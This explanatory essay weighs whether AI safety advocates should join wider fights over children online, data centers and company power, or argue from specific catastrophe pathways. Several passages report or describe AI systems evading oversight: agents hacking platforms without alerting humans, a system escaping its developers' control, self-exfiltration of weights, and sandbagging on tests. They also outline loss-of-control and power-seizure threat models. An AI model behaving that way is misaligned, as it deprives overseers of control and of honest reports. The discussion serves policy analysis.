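# Should AI safety advocates join wider fights over digital life or argue from specific risks?

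## What does it mean to tie AI safety to fights over digital life?

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing catastrophes. The worst of these, called existential risks, are human extinction and the permanent loss of human control over the future. AI safety advocates are people and groups who seek government policy mainly to prevent catastrophes from advanced AI. Some want to join separate fights over digital life, which concern children online, social media, surveillance, jobs, data centers and the power of a few companies. Others want to focus on the specific ways advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Most of the evidence on which approach is better is American and dates from 2025 and 2026, so it applies less well to countries with different parties and laws.

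Suppose a parents' group asks a campaigner to support a bill on children's chatbots, but her main fear is that people will lose control of advanced AI systems. Tulfo and Liu (2026) report in *States Step in Where Congress Stalls on AI Safeguards for Kids* that state lawmakers had introduced 464 bills on chatbot safeguards and AI in health care since 2025. She can lend her group's name and contacts to the chatbot bill, which may not mention loss of control, or spend the same hours on a bill that would make AI developers report when a system breaks out of its test environment.

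An advocate who generally says yes to such requests follows the broad strategy of tying AI safety to fights over digital life. One who generally says no follows the narrow strategy of arguing for AI policy from specific routes to catastrophe and keeping other causes out.

Her answer might reasonably depend on the bill. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *GUARD Act* (2026) would make chatbot companies verify users' ages. According to *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), from Senator Hawley's office, it would also ban AI companions for minors, require chatbots to disclose that they are not human, and impose criminal penalties on companies whose chatbots engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors. The committee approved it unanimously in April 2026, but in June, Tulfo and Liu reported, it still had no date in the full Senate. These measures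 seem unlikely to keep a more capable system under control. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, also objects that the age checks rely on a person's real-world identity and that millions of Americans lack the documents or accounts they call for. An advocate who backs the bill gains parents as allies but may lose civil libertarians.

The Future of Life Institute's *Safe AI for Kids Act* (2026) is a model bill for state legislatures, published in July 2026. The institute is an AI safety group that wants to steer technology away from what its mission statement calls "extreme large-scale risks". Under the bill, a chatbot would have to pass an evaluation before release. The state would assign independent experts with no financial ties to the company, who would try to break the chatbot's safeguards, and their reports would be public. Any substantive change, including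 a change to the model's weights (the numbers a system learns in training), would require a new evaluation. Companies would be liable for injuries to users even if they had taken all reasonable care, and could not use as a defense that the system acted autonomously or contrary to its design.

Someone worried about loss of control would ask for much of that anyway. But the categories that evaluators must cover are mental health, physical harm, data practices, age-appropriate design and financial exploitation, all as they affect minors. None explicitly mentions weapons of mass destruction or a system that resists being shut down. The bill would put procedures for pre-release testing into law but leave the tests that the institute's own mission calls for to a later rule or statute.

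### Common cause, common measure, borrowed concern

People who defend the broad strategy often have quite different links in mind between a harm like chatbot addiction and a catastrophe.

One claim is that the harms have a single source, so people worried about any of them have reason to work together. In Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, Alex McCoy, who heads left-wing coalition work at the advocacy group Humans First, argues that the protests that matter will be about jobs, surveillance, children and data centers. He calls these issues "symptoms" of unaccountable investors and executives concentrating power in their companies. If he is right, weakening those companies' hold also helps prevent extinction, whichever issue people are protesting. That is a big assumption, and it needs an argument about how each harm comes about.

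A common measure requires less, because one policy serves both aims even if the harms have nothing else in common. The Safe AI for Kids Act is an attempt at one. In an earlier open letter, published in October 2023, the Future of Life Institute and Encode Justice, a youth group, asked for three US policies to address both current and future harms of AI. Transformer's *Why pressure on AI child safety could also address frontier risks* reports a comparison with car seats, which makers must test before they sell them to parents. Applied broadly, that kind of testing might also catch models that could help build weapons or escape human control, depending on what the testers look for.

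Another approach is borrowed concern, where an advocate uses one worry only to draw people toward another. John Sherman, a former television producer who now runs campaigns on extinction risk, partly fits this description. He told Transformer that extinction is his primary concern but that "we have to take side roads to get to the destination", by which he means reaching out to people who worry about their children or about data centers. However, he may well care about those things too.

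Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, falls between the last two. In Canadian parliamentary testimony on openparliament.ca, he said he would start with child safety because it is "politically salient and winnable right now". Once the law treats AI like any other industry, legislators could add further standards, such as a ban on selling systems that can teach terrorists to make bioweapons. Both concerns would be addressed by the same kind of measure, but he chose to start with child safety for its popularity.

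Evidence can show that a claim of common cause or common measure is wrong, but borrowed concern depends on motive. The campaigner could check her own motive by imagining that a committee removes independent testing from the bill. If she would leave the campaign, she joined for that measure. If she would stay because children need protecting, she holds the concern herself. If she would stay only for the parents' mailing list, she has borrowed the concern.

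### Routes to catastrophe

The narrow strategy rests on risk pathways. A risk pathway is a stated chain of steps from an AI capability to a catastrophe, and its appeal to a policymaker is that a law can aim at a particular step. Advocates most often have these in mind:

- **Loss of control.** Developers build a system whose goals they cannot fully specify or inspect, and let it act for long periods with little supervision. If its goals come apart from what people want, and it is able enough to gain resources and hide what it is doing, nobody may be able to correct it or switch it off. In 2026, as Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* recounts, swarms of OpenAI's agents hacked the software platform Hugging Face and OpenAI itself without alerting any human, which resembles an early step in the chain and is a long way from the last.
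- **Biological or cyber misuse.** Here a person intends the harm and the AI system supplies the skill. A model that could guide someone through making and releasing a pathogen, or find and exploit flaws in the software of a power grid, would reduce the number of experts that an attack requires.
- **Seizure of power by a small group.** The leaders of a company, an army or a government gain sole command of AI systems that can do the work of soldiers, officials and analysts. Rulers have always needed many people to cooperate, and those people could refuse; with such systems the group would no longer need them.

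Loss of control and seizure of power, at least in their full form, require transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Misuse is possible with much less capable AI. Of the three risks, seizure of power is closest to the fights over digital life, which already concern company power, although breaking up a monopoly and preventing a coup require different laws.

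The FRONTIER Act, which Representative Lori Trahan was rewriting in November 2026, is an example of narrow demands in a bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the new version would expand the reporting of safety incidents and require disclosures and audits for recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to develop their own successors with little human work. A parent of a teenager would find little to care about in these provisions, but the bill's effect on loss of control does not depend on her interest.

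### From experts to the public

For years the question hardly came up, because AI safety advocates were not seeking public support. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* describes how rich donors from the technology industry spent hundreds of millions of dollars over about a decade persuading elite institutions that existential risk from AI deserved their attention. People trained with this money went to AI laboratories, universities, think tanks and the federal government. One reason they worked quietly was that publicity might set off the race they feared. According to Transformer, something like that did happen when Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a 2014 bestseller on the dangers of AI, partly motivated the founding of OpenAI.

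Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* lists several results of working directly with policymakers: President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023, the UK's AI Security Institute, and testing and transparency rules in the EU's AI Act. It also describes how fragile these gains were, since the Trump administration rescinded the order and the EU moved to dilute and delay its act. Gains that depend on a few officials can be lost when those officials leave.

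AI safety advocates began appealing to the public around 2023. That year Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field, wrote in *TIME* that everyone on Earth would die if somebody built a too-powerful AI under present conditions. The article prompted Sherman to get involved. Protests followed, then hunger strikes outside laboratories, then paid work with online creators. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, all the videos on the YouTube channel of ControlAI, a British group, drew just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026, while a single paid collaboration drew 1.6 million. Street protests stayed small. A rally against the AI race in San Francisco in March 2026 drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people.

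By then, the backlash against technology companies had grown large without much help from AI safety advocates. In the summer of 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $17 billion to settle claims by 47 states that its platforms harmed children. The settlement does not mention AI, as a Michigan senator who sponsored a chatbot bill pointed out in WVPE's *Supporters push for Michigan bills to restrict 'addictive' social media feeds* (2026). New York went further in October with a law that bars chatbots from leading minors to believe that the chatbot is human or has a personal relationship with them, according to The Straits Times' *New York passes law restricting children’s use of AI chatbots*. Kate Gage's *AI Factions* cites a count of 75 data center projects, worth $130 billion, that stalled or failed in the first quarter of 2026.

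AI safety had researchers and donors, while the wider fights over digital life had bereaved parents, attorneys general and people angry about their electricity bills, so the appeal of joining them is obvious. Legislators are also combining the issues on their own. Lau and colleagues' summary of the oversight plans of the Democrats who won both houses of Congress in November 2026 ranges from AI companies and data centers to surveillance and online platforms.

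### Who means what by "safety"

*The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) sorts American AI politics into six camps, three of which spent heavily on the 2026 elections. An AI safety campaigner who joins a wider fight will meet most of these camps, and they use the word "safety" differently.

| Camp | Main concern | What "safety" means to it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI safety | Catastrophe from advanced AI | Preventing extinction |
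| AI ethics | Harms AI already causes, such as biased systems and mass surveillance | Freedom from bias and discrimination |
| AI populists | Who holds power and wealth | Protection from unaccountable owners |
| Right-wing populists | Jobs, children, religious values, the industry's political power | Protecting children |
| Pro-industry right | Fast development and a US lead over China | A cover for rules that favor established companies |
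| Pragmatists | The wording of bills | Rules that work in practice |

The entries on "safety" for the AI populists and the pragmatists are inferences from what those camps want; the other four follow Gage's glossary.

Groups with a common opponent may agree on little else. At a conference in Washington in September 2026, Bernie Sanders, a socialist senator, and Steve Bannon, a former strategist to President Trump, both called for significant restrictions on AI. But Texas Public Radio reported that they wanted different remedies. Sanders wanted an immediate pause, a permanent ban on superintelligence (AI more intelligent than humans in every domain) and a treaty with China. Bannon wanted slower development, a national regulator and an end to Chinese access to American AI. It would be hard to combine their policies on China in one bill.

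Another reason the AI ethics camp is an awkward ally is that some of its members think talk of extinction distracts from harms that are already happening, so they see the AI safety camp as part of the problem. The AI populists are more welcoming, but they have their own goals. Gage describes how they treat surveillance, deepfakes and job loss both as real concerns and as "organizing gateways" to demands about power and wealth. An AI safety advocate who hopes to get worried parents to care about extinction risk will therefore compete with organizers who want the same parents to support antitrust law.

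The camps are also divided internally. In AI safety, people around Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute want to shut down AI development, while others see the AI company Anthropic as their best hope. Building trades unions want the construction jobs that a data center moratorium would stop. Among groups that want AI companies to answer for harm to children, some seek age checks and others fight them.

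### A dispute about emphasis

Hardly anyone follows only one of these strategies. The Future of Life Institute campaigns against extinction risk and also drafts bills about children. PauseAI US wants a halt to the development of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks). It told Transformer that it welcomes anyone with any concern about AI, provided they agree with its proposed solutions.

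Anton Leicht, a writer on AI politics, doubts that a popular movement is a good idea and fears that its other causes would push existential risk out of the eventual law. Yet his *AI & Child Safety* urges policymakers to take the momentum behind child safety seriously. He worries that this momentum will be used up on age gates and parental controls, which AI companies can offer cheaply. That worry is compatible with supporting the right children's bill.

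The remaining dispute is over how much of its time, money and name an organization should commit to the wider fights, and who decides when the partners want different things. If legislators offer the parents' group its age limits in exchange for dropping independent testing, the campaigner can't veto the deal unless she arranged for that power beforehand. McCoy replies in Transformer that Congress will address AI one way or another, and that whichever organized constituencies show up will shape the law.

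## Do digital harms and AI catastrophe share causes and remedies?

McCoy's claim of a common cause has a fuller version, which circulated among AI safety advocates in 2023 as the idea of a shared battle. It has two premises and a conclusion:

- The same few companies cause both the harms that AI does today and the catastrophes it may cause later.
- The same actions reduce both, chiefly slowing those companies down and making them answer for what they build.
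- People who disagree about which harms are serious should therefore act together against the companies.

The argument that digital harms and AI catastrophe share causes and remedies is attractive because allies don't have to agree on how capable AI will become. If today's systems are little more than clumsy text predictors, companies do harm by selling them for work they can't do reliably, and talk of superintelligence helps the sales. If superintelligence is close, the same companies are risking everyone's lives without the consent of anyone outside them. In both cases, a handful of executives make decisions for millions of people with almost no oversight. Even a clumsy system could help cause a catastrophe if an army connected it to nuclear weapons. And since developers choose to build these systems, governments could stop them, much as the United States broke up industrial trusts in the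 early twentieth century.

### Do the same companies cause both?

Digital harms and AI catastrophe often share causes and remedies in the United States. OpenAI, for example, sells a chatbot that many teenagers use, and it built the agents that hacked Hugging Face. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) compares the AI ethics camp with one it calls Alignment, which is roughly the AI safety camp. It finds that both camps worry about competitive pressure and limited accountability as root causes of harm.

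But many digital harms result from governments' decisions to use AI, though companies may have supplied the software. Just Security's *Beyond AI Safety Narratives*, an essay by human rights advocates, lists facial recognition in public places, AI tools that have threatened people's access to welfare, and Israel's reported use of AI to identify targets in Gaza.

State projects are a bigger problem for the premise. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) describes an American network of technology companies, financiers and government agencies that the current administration considers critical to military dominance. Jedlička sees a parallel effort in China, where the state is putting vast resources into AI research, partly for military purposes. Weakening American companies wouldn't stop a Chinese state laboratory, and it might encourage the US government to run its own. A government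 with sole command of the most advanced AI would already be partway along the seizure-of-power pathway. A defender of the premise can reply that, by Jedlička's account, a small group of corporations controls leading AI research, so they are the right target for now. That seems correct, but it could soon change.

Openly released models separate the company from the harm in a different way. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model, strip out its safeguards and use it to make fake nude pictures of classmates or get advice on pathogens. Suing the developer doesn't remove the copies people have already downloaded. Yet people who object to company power may see open release as a remedy. Just Security quotes a proposal for decentralized development of small, task-specific models under community control. Such models are unlikely to help anyone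 build a weapon, but openly releasing the most capable models would make misuse much harder to prevent. Bristow and colleagues list the danger of open models among the fundamental questions on which people in the field disagree.

Some failures would remain even if every company behaved well. A laboratory with no investors, no rivals and a conscientious board could still lose control of a highly capable system through an honest mistake, because good intentions don't solve the technical problem of setting the system's goals. In the stereotypes that Bristow and colleagues describe (and warn against), AI ethics treats the root of the problem as social and Alignment treats it as technical. Advocates of a shared battle reply that an unsolved technical problem hurts nobody until someone builds the system, and that a laboratory without competitors could wait. They have a point, since accountability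 can allow time for research, but somebody still has to do the research, and a movement against company power has no particular reason to fund it.

Company power therefore looks like a large contributor to catastrophic risk in the United States now. The shared-battle argument works only if company power is the main cause everywhere, which is much harder to defend.

### Would the same actions reduce both?

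The two camps agree on broad principles to a surprising extent. Just Security's essayists call the current idea of AI safety a distraction, but they want mandatory transparency, human rights impact assessments from a system's design to its retirement, and liability with real remedies. Bristow and colleagues also report that the camps support many of the same policy proposals.

Ethics and safety groups agree less once somebody has to write the rules. An ethics group might ask evaluators to check whether a hiring model rejects qualified women. A safety group might ask them to check whether a model can help with a pathogen, or whether it deliberately performs worse when it detects a test. These evaluations need different experts and data, and a law that pays for one set may leave out the other. If a law pays for both, neither group loses by cooperating.

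Some remedies for one problem could make the other worse. Antitrust action would weaken a company's hold on its users, but splitting one AI developer into three rivals might intensify the race that leads to hasty releases. Merging the developers into a single national project would ease the race but give the government the kind of power that civil libertarians fear most. A halt to advanced AI development comes closest to a shared remedy because it would prevent new harms of both kinds, but it would leave today's feeds, face scanners and companion chatbots running.

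### Should people who disagree about the harms act together?

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. Bristow and colleagues recount that a group of AI ethics researchers criticized the letter for dwelling on speculative risks and disregarding harms that the industry was already causing. By the logic of the shared battle, these researchers should have welcomed a demand to slow the companies down, whatever its motive.

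Their complaint was about the letter's reasons, and reasons affect which policies a coalition will support. According to Bristow and colleagues, perhaps the deepest difference between the camps is how likely they think uncontrollable AI is. Alignment researchers generally expect that somebody will eventually be able to build it, while ethics researchers consider the chance negligible for the foreseeable future. Disputes about urgency, money and proportionate regulation follow from this. An ethics researcher can accept a transparency rule because it helps her own cause, but she has little reason to accept an expensive treaty that caps computing power to protect against something she doesn't expect to happen.

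Supporters of a joint campaign can accept most of this. Under their proposal, each camp can continue its own work and would cooperate with the other only on shared demands. This is easy to agree with, but it amounts to a search for measures that both camps support.

### Social media as a first misaligned AI

The Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that began with social media and later turned to AI, connects the two kinds of harm by analogy. Tristan Harris, a former Google design ethicist, founded it in 2018 with Aza Raskin and Randima Fernando. Their March 2023 talk on the subject has 3.6 million views, according to the center's *The AI Dilemma*. In *The death of consensus reality*, Belshaw quotes Raskin describing social media as "first contact with AI", because an AI system chooses which posts and videos people see.

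Because a platform company can't easily measure whether a post is good for the person reading it, it builds a ranking system that predicts and maximizes what it can measure, such as clicks, comments and watch time. The system promotes whatever holds attention, including things people regret watching. AI researchers call a system misaligned when the goal it pursues differs from what people want, and a feed that maximizes engagement is a simple example.

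*Rewarding Engagement and Personalization...* (2025) describes step by step how such rewards can push people toward extremes.

In *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025), users preferred items near the top of a list and tended to click on items that matched their politics. Users with more extreme views were also more likely to engage actively. A ranking that gives extra weight to active engagement therefore gives these users more influence, even though the rule itself does not favor extreme views. The items they like rise, and more moderate users click on them because they are at the top. Compared with a neutral ranking, where personalization (λ) and the reward for engagement (η) were both zero, a ranking with λ = 1 and η = 100 led both left- and right-leaning users to shift toward extreme content from their own side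 and pay less attention to the center.

The effect of real feeds on society is much less clear. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used a browser extension to randomly assign 9,386 Americans to either the usual ranking on Facebook, Reddit and X or one of five alternatives for six months around the 2024 election. Most of the alternatives promoted posts that might reduce hostility between the parties. The new feeds narrowed the gap between people's warmth toward their own party and toward the other by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. That gap has widened by about 0.6 points a year over the past few decades, so the new feeds reversed two or three years of widening. The overall effect on polarization was tiny, at about 0.03 standard deviations, and there was no detected effect on well-being. Earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram, which limited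 reshared posts or brought back chronological feeds, found no effect on polarization.

These results count against the idea that ranking alone made American politics dysfunctional. They don't rule out a larger effect, because the extension worked only on desktop computers and changed the feeds of only a few thousand people. The people they knew, and the politicians and publishers they followed, kept adapting to the old rankings.

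A more basic weakness of the analogy is that social media ranking systems did roughly what their owners asked. The goal was bad for many users, but the companies could have changed it. Harris says in an interview that Singju Post transcribed that he and his colleagues used to describe the AI behind social media as "a narrow misaligned AI that went rogue", but in the loss-of-control pathway, the developer wants to correct the system and can't. Feeds are good evidence that companies will deploy a system with a harmful goal if it makes money, but they are almost no evidence of whether engineers could control a system capable of deceiving them.

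The incentives differ too. The Center for Humane Technology's *The Issues* describes companies racing to deploy AI "optimized for engagement and market dominance", as if the two went together. In a conversation in the center's newsletter, Harris separates them, saying that many AI companies aren't profitable and are really racing for technological dominance. A ban on engagement-maximizing design would make companion chatbots less addictive, but it probably wouldn't slow a race to automate intellectual work.

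Practical experience with digital platforms does carry over to AI safety. Vykhrest (2025), in *What the AI Safety Debate Can Learn from the Techlash*, draws on her work in TikTok's safety and governance teams. She says that platforms took years to set up a formal way of sharing information about terrorist content, and that adding safety after launch costs far more than designing for it. She recommends risk assessments before launch, disclosure of incidents and evaluation by outsiders. All three could help against catastrophic risks, although she notes that frontier systems pose new problems because they "actively generate, decide and act".

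### Does damaged attention make AI harder to govern?

Governments will have to make difficult decisions about AI over many years, and a distracted and divided public may push them toward bad ones. If so, AI safety advocates should care about social media feeds even if the harms from feeds and the risks from superintelligence share no cause. The writer nayafia considers the way smartphones and social media destroy attention one of the biggest threats to civilization, because it undermines sustained progress on anything worthwhile.

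She offers no data for this, and the effect of feeds on public understanding is hard to detect in experiments. One of the rankings that Stray and colleagues tested added posts from 95 credible news sources to people's feeds, yet the trial as a whole found no effect on news knowledge. However, the trial compared feeds with each other, so it doesn't show how well people would think without any.

It is also unclear whether distraction has made AI policy worse. Despite widespread phone use, the public has stalled dozens of data centers as of 2026, so people can evidently organize around technology when they are angry enough. They may still struggle to follow an argument about inspecting AI training runs, and better attention might help with that.

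The attention argument also depends on when the most important decisions about AI are made. A twelve-year-old whose school bans phones this year will first vote in about six years, so the ban won't affect earlier decisions through her vote. If the decisions come in the 2040s, a generation that concentrates better could matter a lot. The argument is therefore strongest for people who expect transformative AI to take decades, who are also the people least likely to think of AI as an emergency.

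### Losing influence step by step

Gradual disempowerment gives the broad strategy a better argument, because some daily harms would be steps toward the catastrophe itself. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) contrast this gradual process with an abrupt takeover by AI. They observe that people influence large institutions through explicit control, such as voting or choosing what to buy, and also because institutions need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI replaces human labor and thinking, institutions need people less, and explicit control may weaken as well.

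People who lose their wages also lose much of their say over what companies produce. As AI systems write more of what people read and become their companions, people have less influence over which ideas spread. A state with AI officials and revenue from AI has less reason to listen to its citizens. All of this can happen without any AI system rebelling or anyone intending it, and the losses can reinforce one another, since the owners of AI can spend their wealth on politics and AI-generated media can change what voters ask for.

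*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) rates effective human agency from 0, meaning no meaningful agency, to 1, meaning strong influence over civilization's direction. A low value describes the situation at one time. Permanent disempowerment, which would be an existential catastrophe, also requires that people have no realistic means of ever restoring their influence, even if they remain numerous and prosperous. Dependence on AI need not produce disempowerment, according to the paper. On this definition, a country could automate most of its offices without being permanently disempowered, provided that its citizens could still reverse the decision.

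The most concrete evidence comes from states that live on oil. *Position* (2026), a paper that favors taxing AI use, argues that such states have little incentive to look after their people because their revenue doesn't come from their people's work. Governments that lived on taxes from AI might behave similarly. *Position* also claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is not true of Saudi Arabia or Oman. Those two are arguably better examples of disempowerment than *Position* suggests, since many of their citizens live comfortably but have little say in government. Norway is a counterexample, since it was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. This suggests that strong institutions can survive a shift to this kind of revenue if they are in place first.

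Evidence from culture is weaker. *Memetic capture* is the idea that AI could come to shape the values people use to govern everything else.

*Memetic Capture* (2026) describes a spiral that starts with culture, in which bad values lead to bad politics, then to bad regulation of the economy, then to faster adoption of AI. It asserts that recommendation algorithms have already shifted elections and eroded trust in institutions across whole societies, citing a work from 2014. Later field experiments give little support for effects of that size.

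Ordinary chatbot use may lead more directly to people losing influence to AI. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, suggests that before people compete with autonomous AI, they will compete with teams of people and AI. Suppose an analyst lets her AI assistant make most of the judgments in her reports and produces twice as many reports as her colleagues. Employers will favor people who work like her, and more of the important decisions will reflect the assistant's judgments. If this is right, overreliance on chatbots is both a consumer problem and an early stage of losing influence, but this is still a conjecture about the effects of competition.

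Jedlička mainly objects that these scenarios contain no effective resistance. He examines Kulveit and colleagues' account alongside one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which manipulation, surveillance, economic disruption and other harms accumulate until society collapses. Both include feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that would slow the process. Jedlička thinks people would notice what was happening, organize and fight back, so the process might branch or reverse, possibly with serious social conflict.

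His objection partly helps the broad strategy. If resistance prevents disempowerment, then unions, parents' groups and privacy campaigns are some of that resistance, and an advocate who helps them is working on the risk itself. But the same pathway weakens the shared-battle premise about companies, because employers and governments adopt AI to keep up with their rivals, and a perfectly accountable AI industry could still sell to all of them. To prevent disempowerment, people would have to keep some bargaining power, perhaps through a share of the income from AI or a right to have human officials make certain decisions, and an age limit on chatbots does not help them keep it.

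### Which measures serve both?

A measure that serves both aims can be worthwhile even if all of these arguments fail. The table covers eight proposals, with entries inferred from how each would work. A measure marked "both" serves both aims only if legislators write it to do so.

| Measure | Daily harm it reduces, and how | Risk pathway it reduces, and how | Whom it serves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
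| School phone bans | Distraction and social media use, by keeping phones out of lessons | None directly; any benefit to public debate is slow and unproven | **Daily harms only** |
| Age verification | Children's exposure to sexual content and companion chatbots, by blocking their access | None; adults keep access to the same models | **Daily harms only** |
| Chatbot liability | Injuries to users, by making companies pay for unsafe design | Misuse and loss of control, weakly, if companies also owe damages to third parties | Mostly daily harms |
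| Data center moratoriums | Local strain on power and water, by stopping construction | All pathways, slightly, by slowing the growth of computing power, unless developers build elsewhere | Mostly daily harms |
| Incident reporting | Repeated chatbot injuries, by showing regulators a pattern | Loss of control and misuse, by revealing early failures and attempted attacks | Both |
| Whistleblower protection | Concealed harm to users, by letting staff disclose it safely | Loss of control and seizure of power, by exposing hidden test results or secret plans | Both |
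| Testing before release | Chatbots that encourage self-harm, by finding the fault before sale | Misuse, by finding dangerous abilities; loss of control, less reliably | Both |
| International limit on computing power | None directly; existing feeds and chatbots would still run | Loss of control above all, by preventing the training of the most capable systems | **Catastrophe only** |

Chatbot liability is the measure most likely to disappoint an AI safety advocate, because it works by making a company expect to pay for harm, and no company can pay for a pandemic. Its owners lose at most what the company is worth, so any harm beyond that amount adds nothing to the deterrent. Liability might still lead companies to keep better records and test more carefully. STRIPED (2026), a primer for judges from a Harvard public health initiative, urges courts to separate what users post from how a company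 designs its product, since constitutional protection for speech covers some editorial choices but may not cover harmful design. A precedent that treats a feed as a product could later help people sue over an AI agent.

Whether incident reporting serves both causes depends mostly on how an incident is defined. If companies must report only injuries to users, they need not disclose that an agent copied its own weights to an outside server. A children's coalition would give up almost nothing by adding that category, and an AI safety campaigner could reasonably make this a condition of joining.

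Testing a chatbot the day before release is early enough to protect children, because it can't harm a child until the child can use it. But a system that might escape its developer's control is dangerous as soon as people inside the company let it act, which may be months earlier. Children's advocates have no reason to notice this gap. The law would have to require tests before internal use to cover loss of control. Whistleblower protection fills part of the gap because employees see what happens in those months. It may also be the best of the eight against a seizure of power, which would depend on some people keeping quiet.

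Data center moratoriums and an international limit on computing power both restrict the machines that AI needs, but they serve different goals. A town that blocks a data center protects its water and electricity even if the developer builds the same thing two states away. In that case, total computing power hasn't fallen, and AI safety advocates need a limit on the total that also binds the government projects omitted from the shared-battle argument. The town's residents may have no interest in such a limit.

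## Which AI concerns move the public, and does one crowd out another?

A measure that serves both aims still needs votes, and legislators listen more to voters who care about the issue. Most polls measure agreement, which is whether people say they support something, rather than salience, which is how much weight they give it when they vote or act. Most people would probably agree that bridges need more inspections, but few would choose a senator based on that issue.

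In 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, 59% of the public agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. Among those who disagreed, the most common reason, given by 36%, was that other problems were more important, particularly climate change.

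### What people worried about in 2025

In June 2025, the Seismic Foundation, a nonprofit that campaigns for responsible AI, surveyed about 2,000 people each in the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. Its report, *On the Razor's Edge* (2025), found that 60% were concerned about AI replacing human relationships and 57% about mass unemployment. About two-thirds of parents would worry if their child had a romantic relationship with an AI. People who wanted more regulation outnumbered those satisfied with current rules by three to one.

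But the same respondents considered AI a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment, according to *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025). A commenter on *Survey reveals chasm between public and expert views of AI*, a forum post about the survey, points out that AI came last among the problems listed.

Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work at Seismic, explain this by saying that people see AI as one of several forces making their lives harder and less secure, rather than as a separate problem. Those who already feel that the system works against them are the most worried. In Diffusion.Au's study *UK AI Compass*, a former teacher in Lancashire said that AI is "for those people up there, it's not for us."

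Polls that measure simple concern show little or no gap between everyday harms and loss of control. Trippenbach and colleagues cite various polls, including Seismic's, in which around 60% of people say loss of control worries them. People sometimes cite Seismic's work as proof that the public cares least about existential risk, but that result comes from a later American message test that used a different question.

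### The shift of September 2026

In September 2026, two months after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, and his post about it went viral. David Shor, a Democratic pollster, then published figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in his newsletter, thezvi. Shor said that AI's salience had risen as much in one week as in the previous year. 80% of voters thought it very or somewhat likely that AI would cause widespread job loss within five to ten years, and 64% thought it very or somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival. Yet AI ranked only 22nd of 39 issues in importance to voters, about level with crime. Mowshowitz gives no sample size or exact wording for these figures, so small differences between them shouldn't carry much weight.

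A voter can easily give all three answers. She may think it somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity and still care more about her rent. Unlike the question about survival, a ranking makes her weigh AI against other issues. She may also doubt that her vote affects AI, or see no difference between the candidates on it. Politicians spend plenty of time on crime, so a rank of 22nd doesn't mean an issue is obscure.

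Other polls rank AI much higher. Zhang and Johnson's *AI becomes a top global concern* describes a survey of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries by the research firm Public First. Just over a third put AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration and energy security. The survey covered many countries besides the United States. It also asked about the coming years, when people expect AI to matter more, and someone could reasonably rank AI high for 2031 but low for the next election.

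The September shift also counts against the theory that extinction risk can't move the public. Trippenbach and colleagues give three psychological reasons for the theory: people avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and pay less attention to dangers they can't relate to their own experience. They acknowledge that they inferred all this from research in other fields, without direct experiments on AI. By 2026 an AI system had escaped its developers' control and an employee had quit a leading company, which probably made the risk easier to imagine.

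The paper's own search data fit that explanation. Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low through years of open letters and summits, and searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero. Both rose in August 2025, when news coverage of the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had confided in a chatbot, caused searches for "AI suicide" to jump far more. Events involving identifiable people may raise an issue's salience more than the theme a campaign chooses, though neither Shor's figures nor the search data can separate the effect of an event from the effect of its publicity.

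### How the question changes the answer

Pollsters have measured public fear of losing control to AI in several ways, with very different results. Existential Risk Observatory's *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* describes an open-ended question put to 300 people recruited online. Verasight's *People worry AI could dominate humans* reports a survey of 1,509 American adults in summer 2025.

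Pew Research Center (2025) found that Americans were much more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. It also asked those who saw high risks to explain why, and New Space Economy (2025) summarizes their answers.

| Question | Answer | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which three events could cause human extinction within 100 years? | 24% named AI | Existential Risk Observatory |
| Why do you rate AI's risks to society as high? | 17% mentioned loss of human control | New Space Economy |
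| Should reducing extinction risk from AI be a global priority? | 59% agreed | Rethink Priorities |
| How likely is it that AI could threaten humanity's survival? | 64% said very or somewhat likely | Shor, in thezvi |
| How concerned are you about AI dominating humans? | 69% were at least somewhat concerned | Verasight |

The two lowest figures come from open questions, where people had to think of the danger themselves, while the other three questions named the danger. Verasight's 69% also includes 28% who were "somewhat" concerned, so about 41% were very or extremely concerned.

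However, answers to open-ended questions don't always favor everyday harms. In Pew's survey, 27% of those who saw high risks from AI mentioned the erosion of human abilities and connections, while only 9% mentioned job loss. Almost twice as many mentioned loss of control as job loss, though some of them may have meant control over their own lives.

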